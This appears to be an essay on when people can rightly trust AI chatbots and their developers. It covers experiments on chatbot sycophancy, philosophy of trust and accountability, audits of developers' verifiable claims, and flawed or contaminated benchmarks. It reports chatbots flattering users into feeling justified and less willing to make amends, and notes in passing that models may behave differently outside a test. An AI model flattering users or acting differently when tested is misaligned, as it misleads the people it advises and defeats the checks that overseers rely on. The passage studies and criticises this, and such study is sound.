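Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. Those who read the supportive reply considered themselves more in the right, by 62 per cent in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 and 21 per cent.

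The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were with the supportive chatbot than with the other. The figures on trust, quality and future use come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 7, but those on trust used 0 to 7.

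| Participants' answers after the conversation | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 | +9% |
| Trust in its performance | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | +8% |
| Trust in its morality | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 | +9% |
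| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 | +13% |

Flattery changed participants' opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the chatbot. But they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. These effects are more troubling for anyone who hopes that users will abandon a chatbot that serves them badly.

The comparison group's chatbot was instructed to treat participants' behaviour as morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people disliking an adviser that was set against them. A third group with a balanced chatbot would have shown how much. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for this experiment, and nobody established who was right, so some participants may have had good reason to feel justified. The experiments with Reddit posts are stronger on this point because the forum had judged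 the writer to be wrong. All three experiments recorded what people said they intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Telling people that the adviser was an AI did not protect them from flattery. In one of the Reddit experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, but the label did not significantly change how they judged the conflict. Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

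Stanford University (2026) quotes senior author Dan Jurafsky as saying users know that models flatter them. Knowing this in general does not seem to help people recognise flattery in a particular conversation. Participants described the supportive and critical chatbots as fair, honest or unbiased about equally often.

### Trust in performance and trust in character

The experiments measured two forms of trust that psychologists increasingly distinguish. *Performance trust* is confidence that a system is capable and dependable. *Moral trust* is the belief that it has good character. For moral trust, participants answered questions about whether the chatbot was truthful, considerate and genuine, and had integrity and goodwill.

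Whether performance or morality matters more to trust depends on the system. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance mattered more to people's overall trust in Google Maps, while morality mattered more to their trust in autonomous killer drones. A chatbot that gives personal advice seems to need both. The patient wants it to give her accurate information about what happens when someone stops taking verapamil, even if she would prefer not to hear it.

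Flattery raised both forms of trust, although agreeing with someone about a quarrel does not show much competence or good character. People may be judging the chatbot partly by whether it takes their side. Everett and colleagues report that people are less likely to consider an AI unjust when its unfair decision benefits them.

A warm manner can have a similar effect. In one of the Reddit experiments, half the replies sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and half sounded machine-like. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that tone did not significantly change how participants judged their own fault but affected their moral trust in the model. According to the preprint, a friendly tone raised moral trust by about 0.41 points when the reply was critical, and flattery raised it by about 0.61 points when the tone was machine-like.

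The two effects were not additive. The preprint's estimates imply that a reply that was both friendly and flattering gained about 0.39 points over one that was neither (0.41 + 0.61 − 0.63, where the last figure is the estimated interaction), no more than friendliness gained alone. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of a friendly tone could be close to zero. But they suggest that people may take either friendliness or agreement as a sign of goodwill, and that each matters less when the other is present.

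In this experiment, the researchers had the same model, GPT-4o, rewrite each reply in a warmer tone without changing its content. The friendliness was therefore no evidence of goodwill, and any difference in moral trust between the two versions came from the style.

People can also infer goodwill from the job a system does. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that someone who asks an AI for medical advice may expect it to be committed to her health because doctors are. But a chatbot does not take on a doctor's professional duties by answering the same questions. She may also become emotionally attached to it. Manzini and colleagues note that people have become attached to AI companions while knowing they were talking to a machine, so a label reading "I am an AI" may not prevent it.

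A chatbot can be warm without deceiving the user. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a friendly AI tutor that makes a child more willing to practise calculus without giving her false beliefs about what it can do or whose interests it serves. The experiment also hints at a good use for a friendly tone, which raised moral trust when the reply told people something unwelcome. A chatbot could be kind to the patient while telling her to ring her doctor.

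### Trusting the people who built it

Manzini and colleagues presented their account of justified trust in AI assistants at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. All six worked at Google or Google DeepMind. They say that users may trust the assistant, its developers or both, and that in each case they need to consider *competence* and *alignment*. Alignment here means fitting the user's values and interests, and it combines the integrity and benevolence of the 1995 model of trust at work. An assistant deserves trust on their account if it meets two conditions:

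- It has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do.
- It is aligned with the user's values and interests.

For this to be possible, its developers must meet two more:

- They have the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities.
- They have the competence, motives and commitments to build one that is aligned with its users.

The account does not require the assistant to have motives. Manzini and colleagues agree with Ryan that AI systems are not full moral agents. Geoff Keeling, one of these colleagues, also co-wrote the later defence of attributing some beliefs and desires to language models. The two positions are compatible, because a system could have goals in the undemanding sense without being a moral agent.

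An assistant can fail the user by accident or by design. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on a forum where people without expertise discuss their illnesses. It gives persuasive but unsafe advice, which its developers did not intend. They also imagine an assistant that seems to book holidays like a trusted friend but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. This assistant works as its developers intended, but the user misunderstands the arrangement.

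Sycophancy can start out unintended and later become deliberate. A developer that rewards its model for high ratings may not know at first that it is teaching the model to flatter. If it then measures the flattery, finds that users return more often because of it and leaves it in place, it has chosen to keep it. The patient would get the same reply in both cases, so she could not tell from the conversation whether the flattery was deliberate.

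The account is less clear about what counts as the user's interests. Participants in the live-chat experiment preferred the supportive chatbot, rating it higher and wanting to use it again. But if they owed somebody an apology, it may have served them badly and the other person even worse. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that a user's values and interests can be harmful to herself or others, and they leave open whose values an assistant should follow. A chatbot that overrode its users' wishes whenever it rated another choice as better for them would create a different problem. A reasonable middle course for the patient is to explain the risk, urge her to ring her doctor and leave the decision to her.

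### What the developer gains

Of the conditions for trust, developers' motives are the hardest for an outsider to assess. One indirect way is to ask what a company would lose by serving its users badly. A programmer whose AI assistant writes faulty code will often notice when the program crashes, and she can switch to a competitor. A patient who stops taking her blood pressure tablets on an AI's advice may feel better for months, since high blood pressure often causes no symptoms. She would have no reason to complain, and the company would lose nothing. Competition therefore protects people least when they cannot judge the advice, which is also when they most need the adviser to mean well.

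How the company earns its money matters too. If advertisers pay according to how long people use a chatbot, the company gains from any feature that keeps them talking. Flattery may be one such feature, given the 13 per cent increase in people's stated willingness to return. If advertisers pay to have products recommended, the conflict is the same as in the holiday example. A monthly subscription removes the advertiser, but the company still wants customers to renew. Russell Hardin's shopkeeper looks after his regular customers because he wants to keep them, but he could also keep some of them by flattering them.

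Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. This seems slightly too strong. They mention in their preprint that an update to GPT-4o provoked a public backlash for being too sycophantic, so blatant flattery can damage a company. Milder flattery is less likely to cause a scandal, particularly if users mistake it for an honest assessment.

A patient who knows only that a company would profit from flattering her has no reason to assume that it is trying not to. The incentive doesn't prove that the company intends to flatter her, though. It might reduce flattery even if that lowered its profits, and companies that sell to hospitals or law firms may have customers who want to be told when they are wrong.

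### What the developer promises

Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers publish principles they commit to following, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. They also note that a company often suffers little for breaking such a commitment, so they want evidence at three levels: how developers design and test the assistant, how the company runs itself, and what outside bodies require of it.

Some published statements should lower a user's trust. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, criticize AI companies for marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for mistakes. One disclosure they list is OpenAI's warning against using ChatGPT for medical, legal or financial advice. Such a warning can be an honest statement of a product's limits, but it also shows patients that the company has not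 taken on the duties of a doctor, even if the chatbot's manner suggests otherwise. Carson and colleagues say companies tend to put these disclaimers in terms of service that few people read.

A promise is more useful if someone can catch the company breaking it. If a company says its chatbot will tell users when they are in the wrong, researchers can give it conflicts on which people largely agree and count how often it sides with the user. Cheng and colleagues have published their test texts and scoring method, so others could repeat the test on new models. They could do this without the company's help because the promise is about the chatbot's answers.

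A promise about the company's purpose is much harder to test. Suppose the company says that it does not reward its model for keeping people talking, or that advertisers have no influence on its medical answers. A chatbot that flattered everyone would raise doubts about the first statement without disproving it, since flattery can also come from training on ratings collected in good faith. To check both statements, someone would have to see what the company rewarded during training and what it had agreed with its advertisers. The patient can see neither, and if she asked the chatbot, she would have to check its answer too.

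## Why being able to check matters to trust

A company can easily say that advertisers don't influence its chatbot's medical answers. Both an honest company and one that had agreed to recommend a sponsor's painkiller would say this, so the statement doesn't help a patient tell which kind of company she is dealing with.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that we can trust strangers and institutions when we can check what they tell us. Other philosophers worry that a person who checks has stopped trusting.

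### Well-placed trust

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim". People who worry about a "crisis of trust" usually want more trust, but O'Neill thinks this is the wrong aim because some people don't deserve to be trusted. The clients of the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much.

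To place trust in this way, a person needs evidence that the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, according to *O'Neill 1*, a University of Cambridge summary of O'Neill's work. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds motivation to the list, which brings it close to the psychologists' model of ability, integrity and benevolence.

Popularity is not evidence of this kind. In the same lecture, she mocks advertisements that say 50,000 biscuit buyers can't be wrong. A chatbot's popularity is similarly weak evidence that its medical answers are accurate, since most of its users know no more about its error rate than our patient does.

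Publishing more information doesn't necessarily help either. Hospitals give patients long consent forms that many cannot understand. A signature may protect the hospital from liability, but it doesn't help the patient judge the operation. On the other hand, a doctor who keeps her patients' secrets does not lose their trust. O'Neill concludes that deception, not secrecy, undermines trust. If she is right, a company could keep its code secret and still give people good grounds for trust, provided that outsiders could test its claims about the product.

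O'Neill thinks people place trust well by active inquiry, which means tracing a claim to its source, asking questions and seeing whether the answers hold up. Socrates distrusted writing because readers could not question a book. People can question a chatbot, and doing so can expose an inconsistency, but all its replies come from the same source. O'Neill says that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds nothing to its credibility, and asking a chatbot whether it is sure may also add little.

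None of this amounts to a demand for proof, since O'Neill too thinks that people need trust only where they have no guarantee.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose 200 companies each say their system is safe, and 100 of them are right. A patient who picks a company at random should be 50 per cent confident that its system is safe. Hearing the company say so should not change her confidence, because all 200 say it.

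Now suppose an outside examiner checks every company, and that true claims pass 95 per cent of the time and false ones 20 per cent. Of the 115 companies that pass, 95 made a true claim and 20 a false one. If the patient's company passes, she should be about 83 per cent confident that its claim is true (95 ÷ 115). If it fails, her confidence should fall to about 6 per cent.

Her confidence rises only because true claims pass the check more often than false ones. If false claims passed just as often, her confidence would stay at 50 per cent, however official the certificate looked. The result also depends on how many of the claims are true to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 were true, a pass would raise her confidence from 10 per cent to about 35 per cent.

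A company can weaken this evidence without lying. Suppose each company can commission five independent checks and announce only that it passed one. Nearly every company with a true claim will pass at least once. About 67 of the 100 companies with false claims will too, because their chance of failing all five checks is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The announcement should therefore raise the patient's confidence to only about 60 per cent (100 ÷ 167).

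If companies had to publish all five results, the patient could be almost certain that a claim with only one pass was false. About 41 of the 100 companies with false claims would pass exactly once, compared with fewer than one in 30,000 of those with true claims. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but five examiners who use the same flawed list of drugs would tend to make the same mistake.

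The percentages are invented, but they show that to judge a real certificate, someone would need to know who ran the check, how many other checks there were and how often bad systems pass. Outsiders can often learn only part of this now.

### The risk of being caught

Expecting to be checked also influences what companies do and say. O'Neill says that accountability works partly by giving the public evidence and partly by creating incentives. Managers know that their company will suffer if the auditors don't fully approve its accounts, so they have a reason to keep honest ones.

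Suppose a false safety claim would bring a company $10 million in extra sales, and exposure would cost it $50 million in lost customers and fines. The lie pays on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent. If outsiders cannot test the claim, that chance is close to zero.

This deterrent can make even an unchecked claim informative. Suppose fear of exposure leads 75 of the 100 companies with unsafe systems to stop calling them safe. Of the 125 companies that still make the claim, 100 are telling the truth, so a patient who hears it can be 80 per cent confident before seeing any test result. She benefits from the deterrent even if she has never heard of the examiner. If she then learns that the company has passed the examiner's check, her confidence should rise to 95 per cent.

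The risk of exposure deters deceit only if exposure would harm the deceiver. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who gain a reputation for deceit lose the benefits of other people's trust, but that this risk is small in one-off dealings. A start-up that expects to sell its medical app for a year and then close has little reputation to protect. Fear of exposure also cannot directly prevent an honest mistake, though it gives a company a reason to test its product before making claims about it.

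Companies can also avoid the risk by making claims too vague to check, such as "we take safety seriously." If honest companies can easily make a precise claim, customers may reasonably be suspicious of those that don't. But if every company is vague, customers learn nothing from one company's vagueness.

### Does checking replace trust?

You might trust a colleague to drive straight home after work, but secretly follow him to make sure he does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to show how monitoring seems to dissolve trust. The economist Partha Dasgupta, in *Trust as a Commodity*, regards trust as central to all transactions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the view that trust is relevant *before* we can monitor what others do. Someone who watches another person closely enough is relying on her own surveillance.

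Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* that trusting someone with a thing you value means leaving her some discretion over how to look after it. We let a surgeon or a plumber decide how to fix a problem because we could not decide that ourselves. The same discretion lets them do bad work and disguise it as an honest attempt. Supervising every decision would reduce that danger, but we would lose much of the benefit of having help.

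Baier also wrote that trust is "a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots". In her article, this follows a discussion of motives, and she was warning that people who examine why they trust each other may damage healthy trust. Philosophers, however, often quote the line as an argument against monitoring.

One reply to the objection is that trust requires claims to be open to checking, not constantly checked. For example, a tennis club's treasurer might keep accounts that any member may inspect. Two members go through them once a year and the rest never look. The treasurer still decides which bank to use and when to pay the builders, and she could still let the club down. Opening the accounts doesn't imply that anyone suspects her, since the same rule would apply to any treasurer. But a member who stood behind her every time she logged in to the club's account would no longer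 be trusting her.

This reply refutes the claim that all checking destroys trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a negligible amount of monitoring does not, although nobody has said exactly how much is too much. People also remain vulnerable when checks are occasional. In the example of the 200 companies, a patient whose company has passed still faces about a one-in-six chance that its claim is false.

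Claims must be open to checking, but somebody must also check them often enough to make exposure a real risk. If the treasurer discovers that the two members have stopped reading the accounts, knowing that anyone *could* read them will not deter her. How often people need to check depends on how tempting it is to cheat. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, models a person who chooses whether to trust someone or monitor him by judging how tempted he is to exploit her, which depends on his incentives and his character. A penalty for false claims changes the incentives, so it may allow her to monitor less.

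Baier's test for good trust raises a harder problem, because she suggests that trust is morally sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. A husband who relies on his wife's fear of his anger to keep her faithful fails the test, because once she realises this she has a reason to look for ways round it. Similarly, a company that tells the truth only because it fears inspectors has a reason to learn how to deceive them. A company that takes professional pride in its work can remain just as reliable after learning that its customers count on that pride.

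By this test, deterrence alone is a poor basis for trust. But Baier accepts that some fear is proper, for example in trusting strangers not to commit crimes, and that trust is often mixed with other kinds of reliance. We may rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoned food because he cares about his profits, and also trust him not to want his customers harmed. A patient could similarly rely on a company's fear of exposure where its interests conflict with hers, and trust its professional standards elsewhere. *Baier's Hume*, a commentary on her work, reports that she thought people could trust too little, constantly testing each other, or so much that they are afraid to insult anyone by checking at all.

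The objection has less force against checking a chatbot's answers than against checking a friend's. A chatbot's answers will not get worse because the patient checks them with a pharmacist, and she need not worry about insulting it. She mainly loses time by checking. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, as Nguyen holds, she doesn't trust the chatbot while she is checking it. Not trusting it may be right when its answer could harm her.

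### When it pays to check an answer

Whether that time is well spent depends on the chance that the answer is wrong, the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, and the chance that the check would catch the error. Multiplying the three gives the average loss that checking prevents, and checking is worthwhile when it takes less than that in time and money. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong, acting on a wrong one would cost her $200, and the check catches 80 per cent of errors, then checking saves her $8 on average (0.05 × $200 × 0.8), so it is worth up to $8 of her time and money.

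The imaginary chatbot described earlier is right 95 per cent of the time overall, but 99 per cent of the time on common drugs and 59 per cent on rare ones. With the same loss and catch rate as before, checking is worth $1.60 for an answer about a common drug and about $66 for one about a rare drug. A patient who knew only the overall figure would value either check at $8. She might then waste $5 worth of her time checking an answer about ibuprofen, and skip a worthwhile check on a rare combination because it would take $20 worth.

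When the possible loss is large, she should check even a very accurate chatbot. If a bad drug interaction would cost her the equivalent of $10,000, an error rate of 1 per cent would justify spending up to $80 on a check, and a call to a pharmacist usually costs much less. A second chatbot may be free, but it will catch fewer errors if it tends to make the same ones as the first. The rule leaves out false alarms, and a check is less worthwhile if it often leads her to reject correct answers.

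Many people can share the cost of checking a claim about AI. No patient would pay $500,000 to have a chatbot tested, but if a million patients each gained $1 from the results, the test would be worth twice its price. Each patient would also gain if somebody else paid, so they may all wait and the test may never happen.

### Depending on other people's checks

Scientists have long relied on a few people to check things on behalf of many. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe how Robert Boyle and his colleagues established experimental results in the seventeenth century by performing experiments in front of witnesses at the Royal Society in London. Boyle also published reports detailed enough for readers to picture the experiments. Few people had an air pump, so most readers had to take the witnesses' word for what happened. The philosopher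 Thomas Hobbes objected that these gatherings were not truly public, because the Society controlled who could attend. People could make the same objection today about a company that chose its own examiners.

Modern knowledge depends on other people. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1991 that scientists must trust one another's testimony to know what they know. The basic reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody has the time, intellect and experience to establish independently everything that many of us know. When a patient calls a pharmacist about verapamil, nobody involved has checked every step behind the answer. The pharmacist probably looks it up in a reference work. Its editors relied on published studies, and the researchers who wrote those relied on colleagues to measure blood pressure correctly.

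This seems to cause trouble for O'Neill, who wants people to have information they can check and assess for themselves. She accepts that we often rely on a surgeon or a knowledgeable colleague to judge information for us, and that in doing so we already trust the adviser. She also admits that the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. An auditor may be dishonest, and so may whoever audits him.

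Checking therefore still requires trust, but in a different party. This is an improvement if the adviser is easier to judge than the original claim, or has less to gain from deceiving anyone. The patient can't tell whether a company trained its chatbot on sound medical sources, but she can find out that her pharmacist is licensed, and she may remember that he once called her to correct his own mistake. If he earns nothing from the chatbot's success, he also has little reason to exaggerate its quality. Her trust in him could still be misplaced, but she has some evidence for it.

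### How accountability can do damage

Badly chosen checks can make the work worse. In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill criticised the targets and league tables that British governments had imposed on public services. Schools had a reason to choose an exam board that set easier papers, even if its syllabus was worse. Hospitals could shorten their waiting lists by concentrating on certain procedures, whether or not those were the most urgent. Doctors complained that keeping records took time they needed for listening to patients. In the later lecture, O'Neill said of such systems that "people are watching the boxes and not the patient".

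She also points out that people reported less trust in institutions during the decades when governments made those institutions more accountable. This is weak evidence that accountability was to blame. Scandals or hostile newspapers could have had the same effect, and she argues that opinion polls are a poor guide to where people place their trust. Whether checks make people trust AI more is a separate question that needs experiments. Her argument about incentives is stronger because it doesn't depend on the polls.

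The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an examiner publishes a list of dangerous drug combinations and scores every chatbot on it. A company could train its chatbot to recognise only those combinations. If this raised the pass rate for false claims from 20 to 80 per cent, a pass would raise the patient's confidence from 50 per cent to only 54, instead of 83. A check can therefore lose its value as companies learn to pass it, even if the examiner is honest.

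O'Neill calls her alternative *intelligent accountability*. An institution gives an account of its successes and failures to independent examiners who have the time and experience to assess it, and they report what they find. The institution also keeps some freedom to run itself in a way that suits its work. An examiner assessing a chatbot might write new questions for each test, look at how the chatbot fails, and ask the company about cases that a standard score would miss.

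However, an expert's judgement is harder to compare across products than a score, and it gives the examiner discretion he could abuse. It may also be hard for patients to understand. O'Neill warns against responding to this difficulty with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". An examiner could publish the full findings for other experts to challenge, and briefly tell patients which kinds of question the chatbot often gets wrong.

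## How far outsiders can check what is claimed about AI

Experts can challenge an examiner's findings only if they can look at the same evidence, and with AI the developer usually holds most of it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) argues that developers who want to earn trust should make *verifiable claims*, which it defines as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because its publicity mentions safety.

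By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent bodies audit companies, and that companies pay people who find flaws in their systems. They also suggested using software to record how developers built and used a system, and having governments buy computing power for universities so that academics could repeat the companies' tests.

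Brundage and colleagues admit that some important claims cannot be verified. They add that making verifiable claims is only part of being trustworthy, since a developer could make them and still have bad values or not help the people it harms.

### The steps of a check

Suppose a company claims that its medical chatbot flags 95 per cent of dangerous drug combinations. An outsider who wants to check this has to get through five steps:

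1. **A precise claim.** "Dangerous" could mean life-threatening, or it could cover anything that a leaflet warns about.
2. **A described method.** The outsider needs to know which combinations the company tested, how it worded the questions, and whether the chatbot had one attempt at each or several.
3. **Access.** She needs the same version of the chatbot and the same list of drugs. She may also need the training data, to see whether the list was in it.
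4. **A repeat of the test.** Her result should be close to 95 per cent, allowing for chance.
5. **An inference from the result to the claim.** A successful repeat shows that the chatbot recognises the combinations on that list when someone asks in that way. A patient may give a brand name for one drug and forget to mention the other, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

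If an outsider could complete each of the five steps in a check for 75 per cent of claims, and failures at different steps were independent, they could complete the whole check for only 24 per cent of claims (0.75⁵). So even if a company is fairly open at every step, outsiders may still be unable to check most of its claims.

### How many claims outsiders can verify

*From Claim to Check*, a 2026 audit by Chaudhury, examined whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims using only what the developer had released with it. The claims came from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury scored them on a purpose-built rubric whose six fields together assess whether someone else could reproduce the claim. Only 21 per cent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

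The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation. These are failures at the first three steps, so for many claims an outsider would have to stop before she could repeat anything. Wording and protocol descriptions are the easiest to fix, because the developer only has to write more carefully. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at these failures.

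Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the figure of 21 per cent is uncertain. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be from about 13 to 33 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document are likely to share its faults, and another rubric might have given a different figure. The audit also doesn't show that the other 79 per cent of claims are false. An outsider might be able to test some of them by a different method from the developer's.

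Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a different standard. It covered 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and from 24 reports by HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford. On a three-point scale, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 per cent had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsupported. Mahule's 38 per cent and Chaudhury's 21 per cent don't conflict, because a document can support a claim well without giving outsiders enough to test it.

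Promises are often hard to check too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. On the commitment to protect *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. But the scores depend on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing how would score the same as one that did nothing.

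### What developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on what they make public about their leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. One indicator is whether the company has released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of the model's abilities. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

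The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became in a year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged only 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some of the decline does seem real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

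Wan and colleagues report that companies publish many evaluations of their models but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a model scored well because it can solve that kind of problem or because those particular problems were in its training data.

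The index measures openness, not quality. A company could score well by publishing detailed evidence that its chatbot was bad at pharmacology.

### What access allows

An outsider usually tests a chatbot's answers through an *API*, a connection that lets her software send questions to a model on the company's computers. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that API access was the most common way of releasing notable models in 2025, and that developers rarely shared their training code. The outsider can measure how often a model is wrong, but she can't examine how the company made it. The company can also replace the model while she is testing it.

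Some developers release a model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy and test the same version for years. This solves the problem that the team in Bursa had with GPT-5, but releasing the weights does not disclose the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further and released a model with its weights, data and training code.

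Claims about training data are especially hard to check from outside. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without repeating it. So if a patient's messages to a chatbot never appear in its answers, that is only weak evidence that the company did not train on them. Outsiders also cannot find out by questioning a model whether the people in its data consented, or whether the company paid its data workers what it says it did.

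If a company publishes a sample of its data, outsiders can use statistical methods to test whether the model learned from that sample. It is much harder for outsiders to show that the company left nothing out, because they would have to know what to look for. Shen and colleagues think any check may have to start with a complaint from a consumer, data worker or supplier who knows that a statement is false. Auditors with confidential access could examine the data directly.

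The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. They reviewed five summaries from other developers and judged four adequate. The best came from a Swiss project, which suggests that the large companies have the means to publish one too.

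### Repeating a test

A published method describes the test that researchers meant to run, which may differ from the test they ran. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) retraced a comparison of AI models that interpret medical scans from the surviving code and files. The audit led to the withdrawal of the comparison's main claims.

One claim was that a system reduced hallucinations, or invented findings. The test had counted disagreements between the models' reports and existing labels, and nobody had compared the reports with the scans. Another claim concerned how Anthropic's Claude behaved under two sets of instructions, A and B, but the software had given it a third set, C, both times. The benchmark also ranked five models, although the records did not show exactly which versions had answered or whether they had all received the same valid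 inputs.

A careful reader of the original description could not have discovered that A and B were the same, because the mistake was in the software. The public also has to trust part of the audit, because the auditors left the private historical data out of the material they prepared for release.

Even a faithful repeat of a test rarely gives the same score. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the results of its own tests. It kept the standard error of its scores to about 2 or 3 percentage points, so a developer's score 4 points above Epoch AI's could still be due to chance. To detect smaller exaggerations, an outsider would need more questions or more runs, and both cost money.

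### Precise scores that mislead

A claim can be precise and true and still give the wrong impression. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of game-like environments, all solvable by people, in which the player has to work out what to do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

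Both scores came from the same model but different *harnesses*, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The lower score came from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. For the higher score, ARC Prize used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long task.

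The 62.7 per cent score is the better one for comparing Astra with a rival, because the rival's score on the standard harness comes from a test under the same conditions. The 99.9 per cent score may be more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates" the test is true with one harness and false with the other, so readers can't judge it without knowing about the harnesses.

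The benchmark itself may also be faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, AI models fix bugs in real software, and a program runs tests to check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could still score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Because one flaw lowers scores and the other raises them, nobody can work out a model's real ability from its score alone.

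People still quoted the scores despite these problems. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports the index's finding that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year. But *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a published score of 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026. The two figures may come from different models or ways of measuring, but a reader who saw only the percentages could not tell. If a model did score nearly 100 per cent on a test that rejects many correct answers, the most likely explanation would be that it had already seen the expected answers.

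### From one model to "AI"

Independent researchers can also claim more than their tests support. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and estimated that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers they could read in full stated when the tests took place. Of the full papers on models that can write out their reasoning, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether this feature was on.

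Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which researchers put plain questions to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without letting it search the web. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI" does. A doctor might then avoid a much better system because of a result that doesn't apply to it. This error makes AI look worse than it is, whereas companies have a reason to make the opposite error. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

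Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In the drug example, the company claims that its chatbot protects patients and has tested whether it recognises combinations on a list. To connect the claim to the test, the company would need evidence that patients describe their medicines fully enough for the chatbot to recognise the combination, and that they act on its warnings.

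### Mathematics as the easiest case

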